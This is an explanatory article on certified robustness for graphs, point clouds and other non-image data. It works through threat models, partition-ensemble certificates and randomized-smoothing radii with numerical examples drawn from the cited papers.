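# Certified robustness for graphs, point clouds and other non-image data: partition ensembles and randomized smoothing

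## What does a robustness certificate promise, and how is an attack measured on data that are not images?

A classifier is certifiably robust on an input when there is a proof that its answer stays the same under every change to that input up to a stated size. Much of the research on such proofs has dealt with images, where an attacker alters pixels. Many classifiers work on other data, such as graphs of bank transactions, point clouds from laser scanners, text, computer programs and tables. An attacker can change each kind of data in different ways, so a proof requires a definition of what counts as a change and how to measure its size.

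A fraud detector, for example, may receive a graph whose nodes are accounts and whose edges are links between them. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) examined such a detector on data from Amazon and found a fraudulent account that the detector classed as honest once a single edge was added. Changing the length of the username had the same effect. When only that length could vary, between 1 and 10 characters, attacks succeeded on 29.1% of the accounts tested, on a model that averages over each account's neighbours.

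Money launderers have less freedom than that, since they control only their own transfers. Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, simulated launderers who could only reroute illicit transactions to other criminal accounts. Rerouting cut the detector's PR-AUC, a score that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of crimes detected, by up to a fifth. When the launderers rerouted no more than 5% of their illicit transactions, the loss stayed below 5%. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, let gangs add new nodes instead. On a graph of news articles, the share of the gangs' fake items that the CARE-GNN detector passed as genuine rose from 48% to 88%, even though the attackers had prepared the attack on a simpler stand-in model.

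Defenders have tried filters and changes to training and architecture, but have mostly tested them against existing attacks. An attacker who knows the defence can plan around it. Jaccard-GCN, for example, deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features because earlier attacks tended to insert such edges, so an attacker can instead connect nodes similar enough to pass the filter. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) sorted 49 published defences into categories, chose seven before running any experiment, and designed an attack tailored to each of the seven. Most did no better or only slightly better than an undefended model.

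Defences of this sort may still help. Heijmans and colleagues trained their detector on attacked graphs, which reduced the losses considerably, but they tested it with the same attack method they had used in training, so we don't know how it would perform against a different one. A failed attack is generally weak evidence of robustness, because somebody may find a better attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that attacks give an upper bound on robustness, while certificates typically give a lower bound.

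### Radius and accuracy

Partition ensembles and randomized smoothing both start from a **base classifier**, an ordinary trained model, and count its answers as votes. A partition ensemble collects votes on disjoint parts of the input. Randomized smoothing collects them on randomly altered copies of the input (in a variant called randomized ablation, each copy keeps a random subset of the input and hides the rest). The label with the most votes is the final answer, and the **vote margin** is the winner's votes minus the runner-up's. The certificate applies to this voting classifier, not to the base classifier, which may still be fragile.

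A **threat model** is the exact list of changes an attacker may make, together with a rule for counting their size. The **certified radius** of an input is the largest change, in the unit of the threat model, for which the proof shows that the answer does not move. **Clean accuracy** is accuracy on inputs nobody has attacked. **Certified accuracy** at a given size is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly *and* with a certified radius of at least that size. Take five invented accounts:

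| Account | Label correct? | Certified radius (edges added or deleted) |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 6 |
| B | yes | 3 |
| C | yes | 1 |
| D | no | 8 |
| E | yes | 0 |

Four of the five labels are correct, so clean accuracy is 80%. With a budget of one edge, A, B and C qualify, so certified accuracy is 60%. It falls to 40% at three edges, 20% at six and zero at seven. *GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes certified accuracy as a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the budget. An attacker who may change three edges around each account therefore cannot push accuracy below 40%. Accuracy might stay higher, since C and E could keep their correct labels even though this isn't proven.

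Account D has the largest radius but does not count, because its label is wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) base their criticism of the field on this point in *Position*. A certificate gives the distance within which the label is constant, and an input that a criminal has already altered can have one too, so the radius alone cannot show whether an attack has taken place. The certificate is still useful. If an account arrives with a radius of six edges and the criminal changed at most six, the untouched account would have received the same label, because undoing the changes takes as many edge changes as making them, though that label may be wrong.

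A classifier can also easily get a large radius by ignoring information in its input. One that returns the same label for every input has an unlimited radius. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that uses only node features and ignores the edges is perfectly robust to edge changes. Radii therefore need to be reported with accuracy, which usually falls as the radius grows. In the image experiments of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), the classifier with the highest certified accuracy at distance 0.5 reached 49% at that distance and 67% on clean images. The best classifier at distance 3.0 reached 12% at that distance and 44% on clean images.

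### How a graph neural network combines neighbours

A graph consists of nodes, a list of features for each node, and edges that connect pairs of nodes. The task may be to label a single node (is this account fraudulent?) or the whole graph (is this molecule toxic?). A **graph neural network** computes a representation of each node by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours, a procedure called message passing. Liu and colleagues write one round of it as

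h′(v) = σ( W₁·h(v) + W₂·aggr{ h(u) : u is a neighbour of v } + b )

where h(v) is the current list of numbers for node v, starting with its features. The operation aggr is a sum, a mean or a maximum over the neighbours. Training fixes the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector b, and σ replaces negative numbers by zero. After two rounds a node's representation depends on the neighbours of its neighbours, and after K rounds on everything within K steps.

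A few added edges can therefore change a prediction. A much simplified detector might flag an account when the mean suspicion score of its neighbours exceeds 0.5. If a fraudster has two neighbours with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, the mean is 0.8 and the account is flagged. Adding links to two honest accounts with scores of 0.1 lowers the mean to 0.45, which removes the flag even though the fraudster has not changed the account itself. Real networks are more complex, but Liu and colleagues found that those using the mean were more vulnerable than those using the sum or the maximum.

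### What counts as one change

A point cloud is an unordered set of points in space, each with three coordinates and sometimes a colour. A sequence, such as a sentence or a program, is a list of symbols whose order matters. A table holds one record per row, and a classifier usually receives a single row whose cells may contain numbers or categories.

| Input | Usual attacks | Unit |
|---|---|---|
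| Graph | add or delete edges | edges |
| | change the features of some nodes | nodes, or a permitted range for each feature |
| | inject new nodes with their own edges | nodes, edges, or both |
| Point cloud | add, delete or modify points | points |
| | move all points slightly | distance |
| Sequence | insert, delete or substitute symbols | edits |
| Table | change cells in a row | cells |

The size of an attack depends on how changes are counted. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, define the distance between a cloud P and its altered version P′ as max(|P|, |P′|) − |P ∩ P′|, the size of the larger cloud minus the number of points they share. If an attacker replaces ten points in a cloud of 1,000, the clouds share 990 points and the distance is 10, one for each replaced point. Gosch and colleagues count edges that appear in one graph but not in the other, so moving an edge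 counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition. A certified radius of six edges therefore covers only three of the launderers' reroutings.

Attacks of the same size can also affect different numbers of votes. In a partition ensemble, the fixed rule splits the input into **parts**, and the **impact factor** is the largest number of parts that one unit of attack can alter. Zhang and colleagues put it at 1 for an added or deleted point and at 2 for a modified point, because modifying a point may move it from one part to another.

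The choice of unit matters most when an attacker injects nodes, because a new account with 300 links can count as one node or as 300 edges. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) gives two certificates, one that counts every edge of an injected node and one that counts the node once, however many edges it has. If the attacker opens well-connected accounts, a radius of 200 is a much stronger promise under the second certificate than under the first. Choi and colleagues set separate budgets for nodes and edges in their attack, so comparing it with either certificate requires first converting those budgets to the certificate's unit.

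In a sequence, inserting one character at the start moves every later character one place along, so a position-by-position comparison may find a difference almost everywhere even though the attacker made a single edit. A certificate for substitutions alone does not cover such an insertion. In a table, the cells have no common scale, and a count of changed cells treats a corrected digit in an age the same as an income multiplied by a hundred.

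Few certificates cover every change a real attacker can make. Li and Wang found that almost all earlier graph certificates allowed only one type of change, although someone running a fake account can edit its profile, change its links and open more accounts in the same attack. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) still describes graph certificates as limited to restricted attack models and modest budgets.

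### A few large changes or many small ones

Limits on the number of edges, points, edits or cells define *sparse* threat models, in which the attacker may change only a few units but may change each by any amount. In a *dense* threat model, the attacker may change every unit, but the overall change must stay small. The usual measures of that change are L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), L2 (straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes) and L∞ (the largest single change). *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) sets out these measures for neural networks generally.

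In a cloud of 1,024 points scaled to fit inside a sphere of radius 1, a sensor error that moves every point by 0.01 has an L2 size of 0.01 × √1,024 = 0.32 and modifies 1,024 points. Moving a single point by a distance of 1 has an L2 size of 1 and modifies one point. A certificate for L2 changes up to 0.5 covers the sensor error but not the single moved point, while a certificate for up to 50 modified points covers only the single moved point. Neither certificate is stronger, and the limits of 0.5 and 50 can't be compared directly.

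A conversion is possible once there is a limit on how far a single unit can move. If k points each move by at most D, the L2 size is at most D√k, so an L2 radius above D√k covers all such attacks. D is often too large for this to help. In the cloud above, a point can cross the whole sphere, so D is 2 and an L2 radius of 0.5 does not cover even one arbitrary modification. Cohen and colleagues give the same arithmetic for images, where an L2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel or 8 levels in each of 1,000 pixels. The two measures are equivalent only for yes-or-no data, where k flipped entries always have an L2 size of √k.

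Some changes fall outside both. Rotating the cloud by a quarter turn moves nearly every point, most of them far, but the object stays the same. Cullen and colleagues warn that ordinary distance certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

### When the attack comes, and what the proof relies on

All the attacks so far are evasion attacks, which alter an input after training. In *poisoning*, the attacker alters the training data before the model is trained on them. The size of the attack may be counted in flipped training labels or in changed edges in the training graph. When the accounts to be classified and the accounts used for training are in one large graph, the distinction is mostly one of timing. An extra edge is poisoning if it is added before training and evasion if it is added afterwards. The proofs still differ because poisoning can change the model itself, so a radius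 for changes at test time gives no protection against flipped labels. Gosch and colleagues certify against label flips, edge changes, or both together, in which case they add the two counts.

A **deterministic certificate** is always correct if its assumptions hold. A **probabilistic certificate** comes from random samples and may be wrong with a small stated probability. Cohen and colleagues limited this probability to 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean one wrong guarantee in every 1,000 classifications on average, which they consider too many for security-critical systems. The true rate can be lower than 0.1%, but a platform that certifies a million accounts still has to allow for up to 1,000 radii that are too large, without knowing which ones. When a radius is too large, some change inside the supposed safe region would alter the answer, though the original label may still be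 correct.

Certificates also differ in what they use from the model. Liu and colleagues analyse the weights. They translate every layer of the network and every permitted change into a system of constraints, then use a solver to check whether any permitted graph produces a different label. If the solver finds none, the label is certified, and if it finds one, that graph is a successful attack. Their threat model lists which edges the attacker may touch, with one budget for the whole graph and another for each node, and sets a range for every feature. The computation required grows quickly with the number of edges on that list. Li and colleagues explain that the problem itself is hard. Exact verification of neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Faster approximate methods exist, but they often fail to certify inputs that are robust.

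The two voting methods use only the base classifier's answers, so they work with almost any architecture, including networks far too large for a solver. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every weight. However, the proof must hold for the least favourable base classifier that could have produced the same votes. Zhang et al. and Cohen et al. each prove that no larger radius is possible for their method without further information about the model. The actual model may well withstand more than the certificate covers, but finding out how much more would require examining the model's internals.

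## How does dividing an input into parts and voting produce a guarantee?

A partition ensemble limits how many votes an attacker can change. Each unit of the input, such as a point or an edge, belongs to exactly one part, so an attacker who changes a few units alters only the parts that contain them. If the winning label has a large enough lead, it still wins however the votes from those parts change.

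Zhang and colleagues build such an ensemble for point clouds as follows:

1. Write the coordinates of each point as a string of characters and apply a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any string into a large whole number.
2. Divide that number by m, the chosen number of parts. The remainder decides which part the point joins.
3. Run the base classifier on every part that contains at least one point.
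4. Return the label with the most votes. If several labels tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed order.

The part a point is assigned to must depend only on the point itself. If points were assigned by their position in a file, the first to part 1, the second to part 2 and so on, an attacker could insert one point at the top. This would move every later point into a different part and could affect every vote. If a hash of each point determines its part, inserting a point leaves all the others where they are. The hash function doesn't have to be secret, because the proof holds even if the attacker chooses exactly which parts to hit. Ties between labels must be broken in a fixed order, because a random choice could give the same cloud two different answers.

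### From votes to a radius

Let y be the winning label, with M(y) votes, and let z be any rival, with M(z) votes. An attacker changes t units. If the impact factor is τ, at most τt parts differ from before. The remaining parts have exactly the same contents, so the base classifier gives them the same labels. In the worst case, every altered part used to vote for y and now votes for z. The new totals are then

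M(y) − τt for y, and M(z) + τt for z.

Each altered part reduces the margin by two, because y loses a vote and z gains one. Label y still wins if

M(y) − τt ≥ M(z) + τt + b

where b is 0 if y comes before z in the tie order and 1 if it comes after. Solving for t gives t ≤ (M(y) − M(z) − b) / 2τ. The inequality has to hold for every rival and t is a whole number, so the certified radius is

r = ⌊ (M(y) − max[M(z) + b]) / 2τ ⌋

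where the maximum runs over all rivals and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

Suppose a point cloud is divided into 400 parts, of which 310 vote "chair", 40 vote "table" and the other 50 are scattered over other labels. The margin is 270. An added point alters one part, which can reduce the margin by at most 2, so 270 / 2 = 135 additions can at worst produce a tie at 175 votes each. The radius is therefore 135 added points if "chair" comes first in the tie order and 134 if "table" does. A modified point can alter two parts and reduce the margin by 4, so the radius for modifications is 270 / 4 rounded down, which is 67. After 67 modifications "chair" still has at least 176 votes against 174, so the tie order doesn't matter, but one more modification could reverse the result.

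The tie correction that Xia and colleagues print for graphs can give too large a radius. When the winner has two votes, the runner-up has one and the winner comes first in the tie-breaking order, it gives a radius of 1. The correct radius is 0, because altering a single part can change the vote from 2–1 to 1–2.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the votes alone cannot justify a larger radius by constructing a base classifier that casts the same votes on the original cloud but switches to the runner-up on every part an attacker has changed. In the example, adding one point to each of 136 parts that voted "chair" would then produce 174 votes for "chair" and 176 for "table". No one can rule out such a classifier from the original votes alone.

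### How many parts?

Even a unanimous vote among m parts has a margin of only m, so the radius cannot exceed m/2 added or deleted points, or m/4 modified ones. With 400 parts, the limits are 200 and 100. More parts raise these limits, but each part contains less of the input. A cloud of 10,000 points yields 25 points per part when m is 400 and 10 when m is 1,000. Zhang and colleagues found that clean accuracy was higher with fewer parts, but certified accuracy fell to zero at smaller attack sizes.

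A larger m can also shrink the radius. With 100 parts, a vote of 90 to 5 gives a radius of 42 added points. If the same cloud is divided into 400 parts and the base classifier is less accurate on the smaller parts, the vote might be 200 to 180, for a radius of 10. Quadrupling the number of parts increases the radius only if the winner's lead, as a share of all votes, falls by less than a factor of four.

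The base classifier must therefore label parts well, and parts look quite different from whole inputs. A network trained on point clouds of complete chairs may not recognise a chair from 25 scattered points. The usual remedy is to divide the training clouds in the same way, give each part the label of its cloud and train on the parts. This gave Zhang and colleagues their highest certified accuracy, and Xia and colleagues saw a similar benefit on graphs.

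Part sizes should also be similar, because the first few points in a part usually add more information than later ones. An overfull part therefore gains less accuracy than a nearly empty part loses. Zhang and colleagues normally use MD5, a standard hash function with nearly uniform output. When they replaced it with a rule based on the average of a point's coordinates, part sizes varied more and certified accuracy fell.

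### Deep Partition Aggregation

The method began as a defence against poisoning. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divided a training set into parts, assigning each image by the remainder when the sum of its pixel values is divided by the number of parts. They trained a separate base classifier on each part, and all the classifiers voted on every test image. Later researchers applied the same vote to parts of a single input, such as a point cloud, a graph or, in *Feature Partition Aggregation*, the features in a row of a table.

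The same proof works when the unit is a training example. Inserting or deleting an example alters one part, which changes one classifier and at most one vote. Levine and Feizi count a modified example as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, which gives the same guarantee as counting one change with an impact factor of 2. Training must produce exactly the same classifier when its part has not changed, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples within each part and fixed the random seed.

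They tested the method on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs of ten kinds of object. The median radius below is the number of inserted or deleted training images at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| Training set | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one base classifier | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
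|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

On MNIST, base classifiers that are wrong half the time still produce a vote that is right 93% of the time, because the wrong answers are spread over nine other digits. Using more parts therefore increases the median radius on MNIST, but it reduces the radius on CIFAR-10, where 200 photographs are too few to learn from.

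The best number of parts depends on how much data the task requires. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) generalizes this idea, proposing that the number of poisoned examples any learner can withstand is roughly proportional to the training set's size divided by the number of clean examples needed for an accurate prediction. If the conjecture is true, partitioning with the most data-efficient base learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

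The trade-off is much milder when the attacker can change only the labels. The images are then trustworthy, so every base classifier can learn from all of them and only the labels need dividing. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi raised the accuracy of a base classifier from 23.20% to 75.83% this way. The median radius was 392 flipped labels, compared with 175 for the best earlier certificate.

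Sorting the images and assigning them to parts in turn can also make the parts equal in size. This is safe against label flips, which leave the order intact, but it would be unsafe if an attacker could insert images, since one insertion would shift the images after it. On MNIST with 1,200 parts, equal sizes increased the median radius from 460 flips to 485. On CIFAR-10 they made little difference.

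In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi came close to the m/2 limit. To tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, they sorted the unlabelled images into two clusters, then gave each of 13,007 parts a single label. Each label was in effect a vote on which cluster was which digit. Certified accuracy was 95.5% even with 5,952 flipped labels, or 45.8% of the total. This works because the two clusters almost coincide with the two digits, which is unusual.

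Dividing the data into disjoint parts exposes only slightly more classifiers to flipped labels than drawing random subsets does. Levine and Feizi calculate that if each classifier uses 50 of 60,000 labels and an attacker flips 200, about 15.4% of random subsets contain a flipped label, compared with at most 16.7% of disjoint parts. With disjoint parts, however, the certificate is deterministic and needs only one trained model per part.

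The guarantee extends to backdoor attacks, in which the attacker poisons the training set and later adds a trigger, such as a small pattern, to a test image. A certificate for the image with the trigger guarantees that the image gets the same label as it would have if the training data were clean. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this helps only if the trigger would fail against a model trained on clean data.

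### Finite aggregation

The margin theorem assumes that every altered part voted for the winner before it was altered. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) makes this assumption less pessimistic by letting the parts overlap. The method splits the training set into m × d pieces and trains m × d classifiers, each on d of the pieces. Each classifier still sees 1/m of the data on average, and each example still influences 1/m of the classifiers. With d = 1, the method is the same as Deep Partition Aggregation.

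The improvement comes from knowing which classifiers share a piece. If an attacker poisons a piece, d known classifiers may change their votes. Those that already vote for the rival z cannot increase its total, and those that vote for a third label cannot reduce the total for y. The largest possible loss of margin is therefore

d + (votes for y among the d classifiers) − (votes for z among the d classifiers).

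This is at most 2d, the loss that the simpler theorem assumes for every piece. For an attack on t examples, Wang and colleagues add up the t largest losses and check whether the margin exceeds the sum, with the usual correction for ties.

In the paper's example, six classifiers use disjoint parts of the data. Three vote "cat", and the other three vote "dog", "deer" and "bird". One poisoned example can change a "cat" vote to "dog", which produces a 2–2 tie. With twelve classifiers on overlapping parts, the clean vote splits in the same proportions, 6–2–2–2. Each piece of data now reaches two classifiers, and in this example those two always disagree on the clean vote. One poisoned example can therefore remove at most one "cat" vote while adding two "dog" votes, so "cat" still wins 5 to 4.

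On CIFAR-10 with m = 50 and d = 32, certified accuracy against ten inserted or deleted images rose from 46.44% to 50.31%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The largest gains were 3.05 percentage points on MNIST and 4.77 on a set of traffic signs. These gains are modest for 32 times as many models (1,600 instead of 50 on CIFAR-10).

Wang and colleagues also measured another reason certified accuracy is pessimistic. The usual calculation lets the attacker choose different poisoned examples for each test image, although a real attacker must use one poisoned training set for all of them. For a single change on CIFAR-10 with 50 disjoint parts, requiring the same poisoned set for every test image raised the guaranteed accuracy from 67.85% to 68.79%. They did this for only one change because the amount of computation grows quickly with more changes.

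### Opening the base models

Both certificates so far assume that one change is enough to alter the vote of any base classifier it reaches. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead compute, for every base classifier and label, the fewest training labels that must be flipped to make the classifier vote for that label. They then look for the attack that changes the ensemble's prediction with the fewest flips.

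Suppose five classifiers choose between two labels and vote 4 to 1. The margin is 3, so the margin theorem gives a radius of 1. To change the result, an attacker has to change the votes of two of the four classifiers in the majority. If changing those four votes takes 3, 5, 6 and 9 flips respectively, the smallest successful attack uses 3 + 5 = 8 flips, so the ensemble withstands up to 7.

With more than two labels, the attacker can move a vote from the winner to the rival, which closes the gap by two, or move a vote from the winner to a third label or from a third label to the rival. Either of the last two moves closes the gap by one and may need fewer flips. For each part, the attacker chooses one of the available moves or leaves the vote unchanged, aiming to close the gap with the fewest total flips. This is a multiple-choice knapsack problem, which can be hard in general. Here, the gap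 is never larger than the number of parts, so a standard algorithm solves the problem in time that grows with the square of that number. Mohgaonkar and colleagues solve it for each rival and subtract one from the smallest answer. They only need to check whether the rival overtakes the original winner, because if a third label ends up in front, the ensemble's answer has changed anyway.

Finding the number of flips for each classifier is harder. Mohgaonkar and colleagues mainly study networks with infinitely wide layers, because training such a network is equivalent to fitting a simpler model called a kernel method. Under the settings they choose, the model's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. With two possible labels, the best attack flips the training labels that contribute most to the current prediction, one by one, until the sum changes sign. With more than two, they compute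 upper and lower bounds that nearly coincide.

On CIFAR-10, the median certified radius was 219 flipped labels with 10 parts, while the margin theorem alone can certify at most 5 with that many parts. With 1,000 parts, the median was 173. On MNIST, it was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. When there are many parts, each classifier has so few labels that flipping one often changes its vote, and the new certificate gives the same radius as the margin theorem.

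These results cast doubt on the idea that a large radius requires many parts, but they depend on the base model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues obtained them with strong regularisation, which limits the influence of individual labels. When regularisation was very weak, more parts increased the radius. Levine and Feizi had also reached larger radii than 219 and 356 on these datasets, with medians of 392 on CIFAR-10 and 645 on MNIST, using other base models and many more parts. Their medians cover all test images, whereas the 2026 figures exclude misclassified ones, so the comparison if anything favours the newer method.

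In some tests, dividing the data lowered certified accuracy. On the task of telling 1 from 7, a single network trained on all the data kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at an attack size where the best ensemble had dropped to zero. However, the flip counts are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and for real networks they are approximations that improve with width.

The same knapsack calculation could in principle enlarge the certified radius for a divided graph or point cloud. It would require knowing how many edges or points an attacker must alter to change each part's vote. For ordinary networks, finding that number requires exact verification, which takes a lot of computation, though small parts might make it more manageable.

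### Choosing parts that vote well

Choosing parts that produce a wider margin also enlarges the radius. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) does this for federated learning, in which many devices, called clients, train a shared model by sending updates to a server without sharing their data. The size of an attack is the number of malicious clients. An earlier method, FLCert, hashes each client's ID to assign it to a group, trains one model per group and has the models vote. Each malicious client can then alter only one vote, so the margin theorem applies with an impact factor of 1.

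Random groups work poorly when clients hold very different data. Nakada and colleagues simulated 100 clients, each with images of only two of the ten MNIST digits. A random group of about five clients can easily lack some digits, and its model will rarely vote for a digit missing from its training data. In CARVY-FL, every client trains briefly and sends its update to the server, which clusters similar updates to estimate which clients hold similar data. The server then builds each group by taking one client from each cluster, so the group covers as many digits as possible.

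With 50 training images per client, this produced 20 groups. Clean accuracy was 90.2%, similar to the 89.7% for random grouping, but certified accuracy stayed above 80% with up to five malicious clients, compared with two for random grouping. It stayed above 60% with up to nine, close to the limit of ten for 20 groups. Grouping similar clients together reduced clean accuracy to 26.7%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, CARVY-FL tolerated up to about twice as many malicious clients as random grouping, but its results varied more in some settings because the clustering occasionally failed.

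CARVY-FL's grouping improves the margin but narrows the guarantee. A hash of an identification number places each client independently of the others, whereas CARVY-FL forms its groups from updates that a malicious client can manipulate. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may influence its own cluster in this way. A false update could also change how the server clusters and groups honest clients, and one attacker might then affect several votes. The researchers calculated certified accuracy from groups formed without any malicious clients, so the guarantee covers clients that turn malicious after the server has fixed the groups, but not an attacker who interferes with the grouping.

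## How does voting over noisy copies produce a guarantee?

Randomized smoothing usually adds noise to the whole input, so it cannot rely on parts the attacker left untouched, as a partition ensemble does. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, noisy copies of the attacked input look much like noisy copies of the original, so the votes are nearly the same for both.

The proof uses probabilities instead of a finite count of votes. Given a random noisy copy of an input x, the base classifier returns each label with some probability. The **smoothed classifier** returns the most probable label. That label has probability pA, and the runner-up has probability pB. A certificate needs a lower bound on pA and an upper bound on pB that hold after an attack changes x.

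### How overlapping noise limits the damage

Suppose the input is a single number x and the noise is uniform between −γ and γ, so the noisy copies are spread evenly from x − γ to x + γ. An attacker who shifts x by δ shifts this interval by δ, and the old and new intervals overlap on all but a fraction δ/(2γ) of their length. The base classifier gives the copies in the overlap the same labels as before. A label with probability p can lose only the votes from the part of the old interval outside the overlap, so it keeps at least p − δ/(2γ). If p is 0.9, the label still has more than half the votes for any shift below 0.8γ.

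Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) use uniform noise as an introductory example in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. They show that the same radius, γ(2p − 1), holds for the L1 distance when the input has many coordinates. This radius can never exceed γ, even if every copy gets the same label.

Gaussian noise has no such limit and can in principle move any input to any point. Every noisy copy of the original could also have come from the attacked input, though usually with a different likelihood. Computing the guaranteed share of votes now requires finding the base classifier that would lose the most votes under attack.

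Let P be the distribution of noisy copies around the original and Q the distribution around the attacked input. The base classifier gives the winning label to some set S of possible copies, and we know only that P(S) = pA. The worst case is the set that meets this condition with the smallest Q(S). The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, shows that we can build this set by adding copies in descending order of the likelihood ratio P/Q until P(S) reaches pA. These copies supply many votes on the original and as few as possible on the attacked input.

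### The Gaussian radius

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, the ratio P/Q depends only on how far a copy lies in the direction of the attack. The worst set S is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ the reverse, which turns a share back into a position. The boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the original for S to have probability pA. An attack of L2 size ‖δ‖ moves the centre of the noise that much closer to the boundary, which leaves the winning label with a probability of at least

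Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

The same argument in reverse shows that the runner-up can rise to at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ ). The winner stays ahead as long as the first expression is larger than the second. Since Φ always increases, this is the same as requiring Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the radius that Cohen and colleagues proved:

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ).

With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two positions are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.125 × 4.652 = 0.58. An attack of size 0.25 could reduce the winner's probability from 0.99 to about 0.91 at worst, and an attack would have to reach size 0.58 to reduce it to one half. The radius would be 0.32 with pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, and 0.77 with pA = 0.999 and pB = 0.001.

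The worst-case base classifier is linear, with a flat boundary between its labels. Smoothing leaves a two-label linear classifier unchanged, and R is the exact distance from the input to the boundary. A neural network has curved boundaries, so its smoothed version can be more robust than R indicates. Earlier researchers also derived radii for Gaussian noise, but their looser inequalities gave smaller values for the same votes.

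Doubling σ doubles the radius if pA and pB stay the same, but they rarely do, because the base classifier has to recognise the input through more noise. It has to learn this in training, because in high dimensions a noisy image hardly ever resembles a clean one. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on images with the same noise that they later used for certification. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) confirms that without noise in the training data, predictions fluctuate and certified accuracy falls sharply.

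### Noise for discrete data

Gaussian noise suits coordinates and brightness levels but not graph edges, because an edge is either present or absent, and adding 0.3 to it gives a value that means neither. For discrete data like this, Lee and colleagues keep each unit unchanged with a fixed probability and otherwise replace it with one of its other possible values, chosen at random. They measure the size of an attack by the number of units it changes.

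The Neyman–Pearson argument still applies, and the calculation only has to cover a short list of regions, because noisy copies with exactly the same likelihood ratio can be grouped into one region. Within a region, only the total probability of the copies that vote for the winner matters. The worst case assigns the winner's votes to regions in order of likelihood ratio, starting with the highest, until their total probability reaches pA, using only a fraction of the last region if necessary.

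Suppose an input consists of yes-or-no entries, the noise flips each entry with probability 0.2, and an attacker has changed two entries. The other entries have the same distribution in noisy copies of the original and altered inputs, so only the two changed entries matter.

| State of the two attacked entries in the noisy copy | Probability from the original | Probability from the attacked input | Ratio |
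|---|---|---|---|
| both have their original value | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 |
| one has its original value | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |
| neither has its original value | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1/16 |

If pA is 0.99, the worst-case classifier uses all of the first two regions, which total 0.96, and three quarters of the last region (0.03 of its 0.04). On the attacked input, these copies have a total probability of 0.04 + 0.32 + 0.75 × 0.64 = 0.84, so the label keeps its majority. The same calculation for three changed entries gives 0.48, which is below one half, so the certified radius is two entries. If pA were 0.95, two changes could reduce the label's probability to 0.35, and the radius would be one.

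The number of regions determines how long the calculation takes. Lee and colleagues' division can produce up to (d + 1)² regions for an input with d units. For ImageNet photographs, they needed about four days to compute the required pA for one noise level and one radius. The result depends only on the input size and the noise, so they could reuse it for every image and model. In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) showed that yes-or-no data need only r + 1 regions for r changes, as in the table, however large the input. They also let the noise delete existing edges and add new ones at different rates, which matters for graphs with few edges.

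Discrete noise can justify a larger radius than Gaussian noise even when the base classifier receives identical inputs. Adding Gaussian noise to a yes-or-no entry and rounding the result to 0 or 1 is equivalent to flipping the entry at random. The Gaussian certificate must also cover base classifiers that use the unrounded numbers, which the discrete certificate doesn't have to cover. On black-and-white versions of the MNIST digits, Lee and colleagues certified an average radius of 3.46 pixels for one model with the discrete analysis and 1.80 with the Gaussian one.

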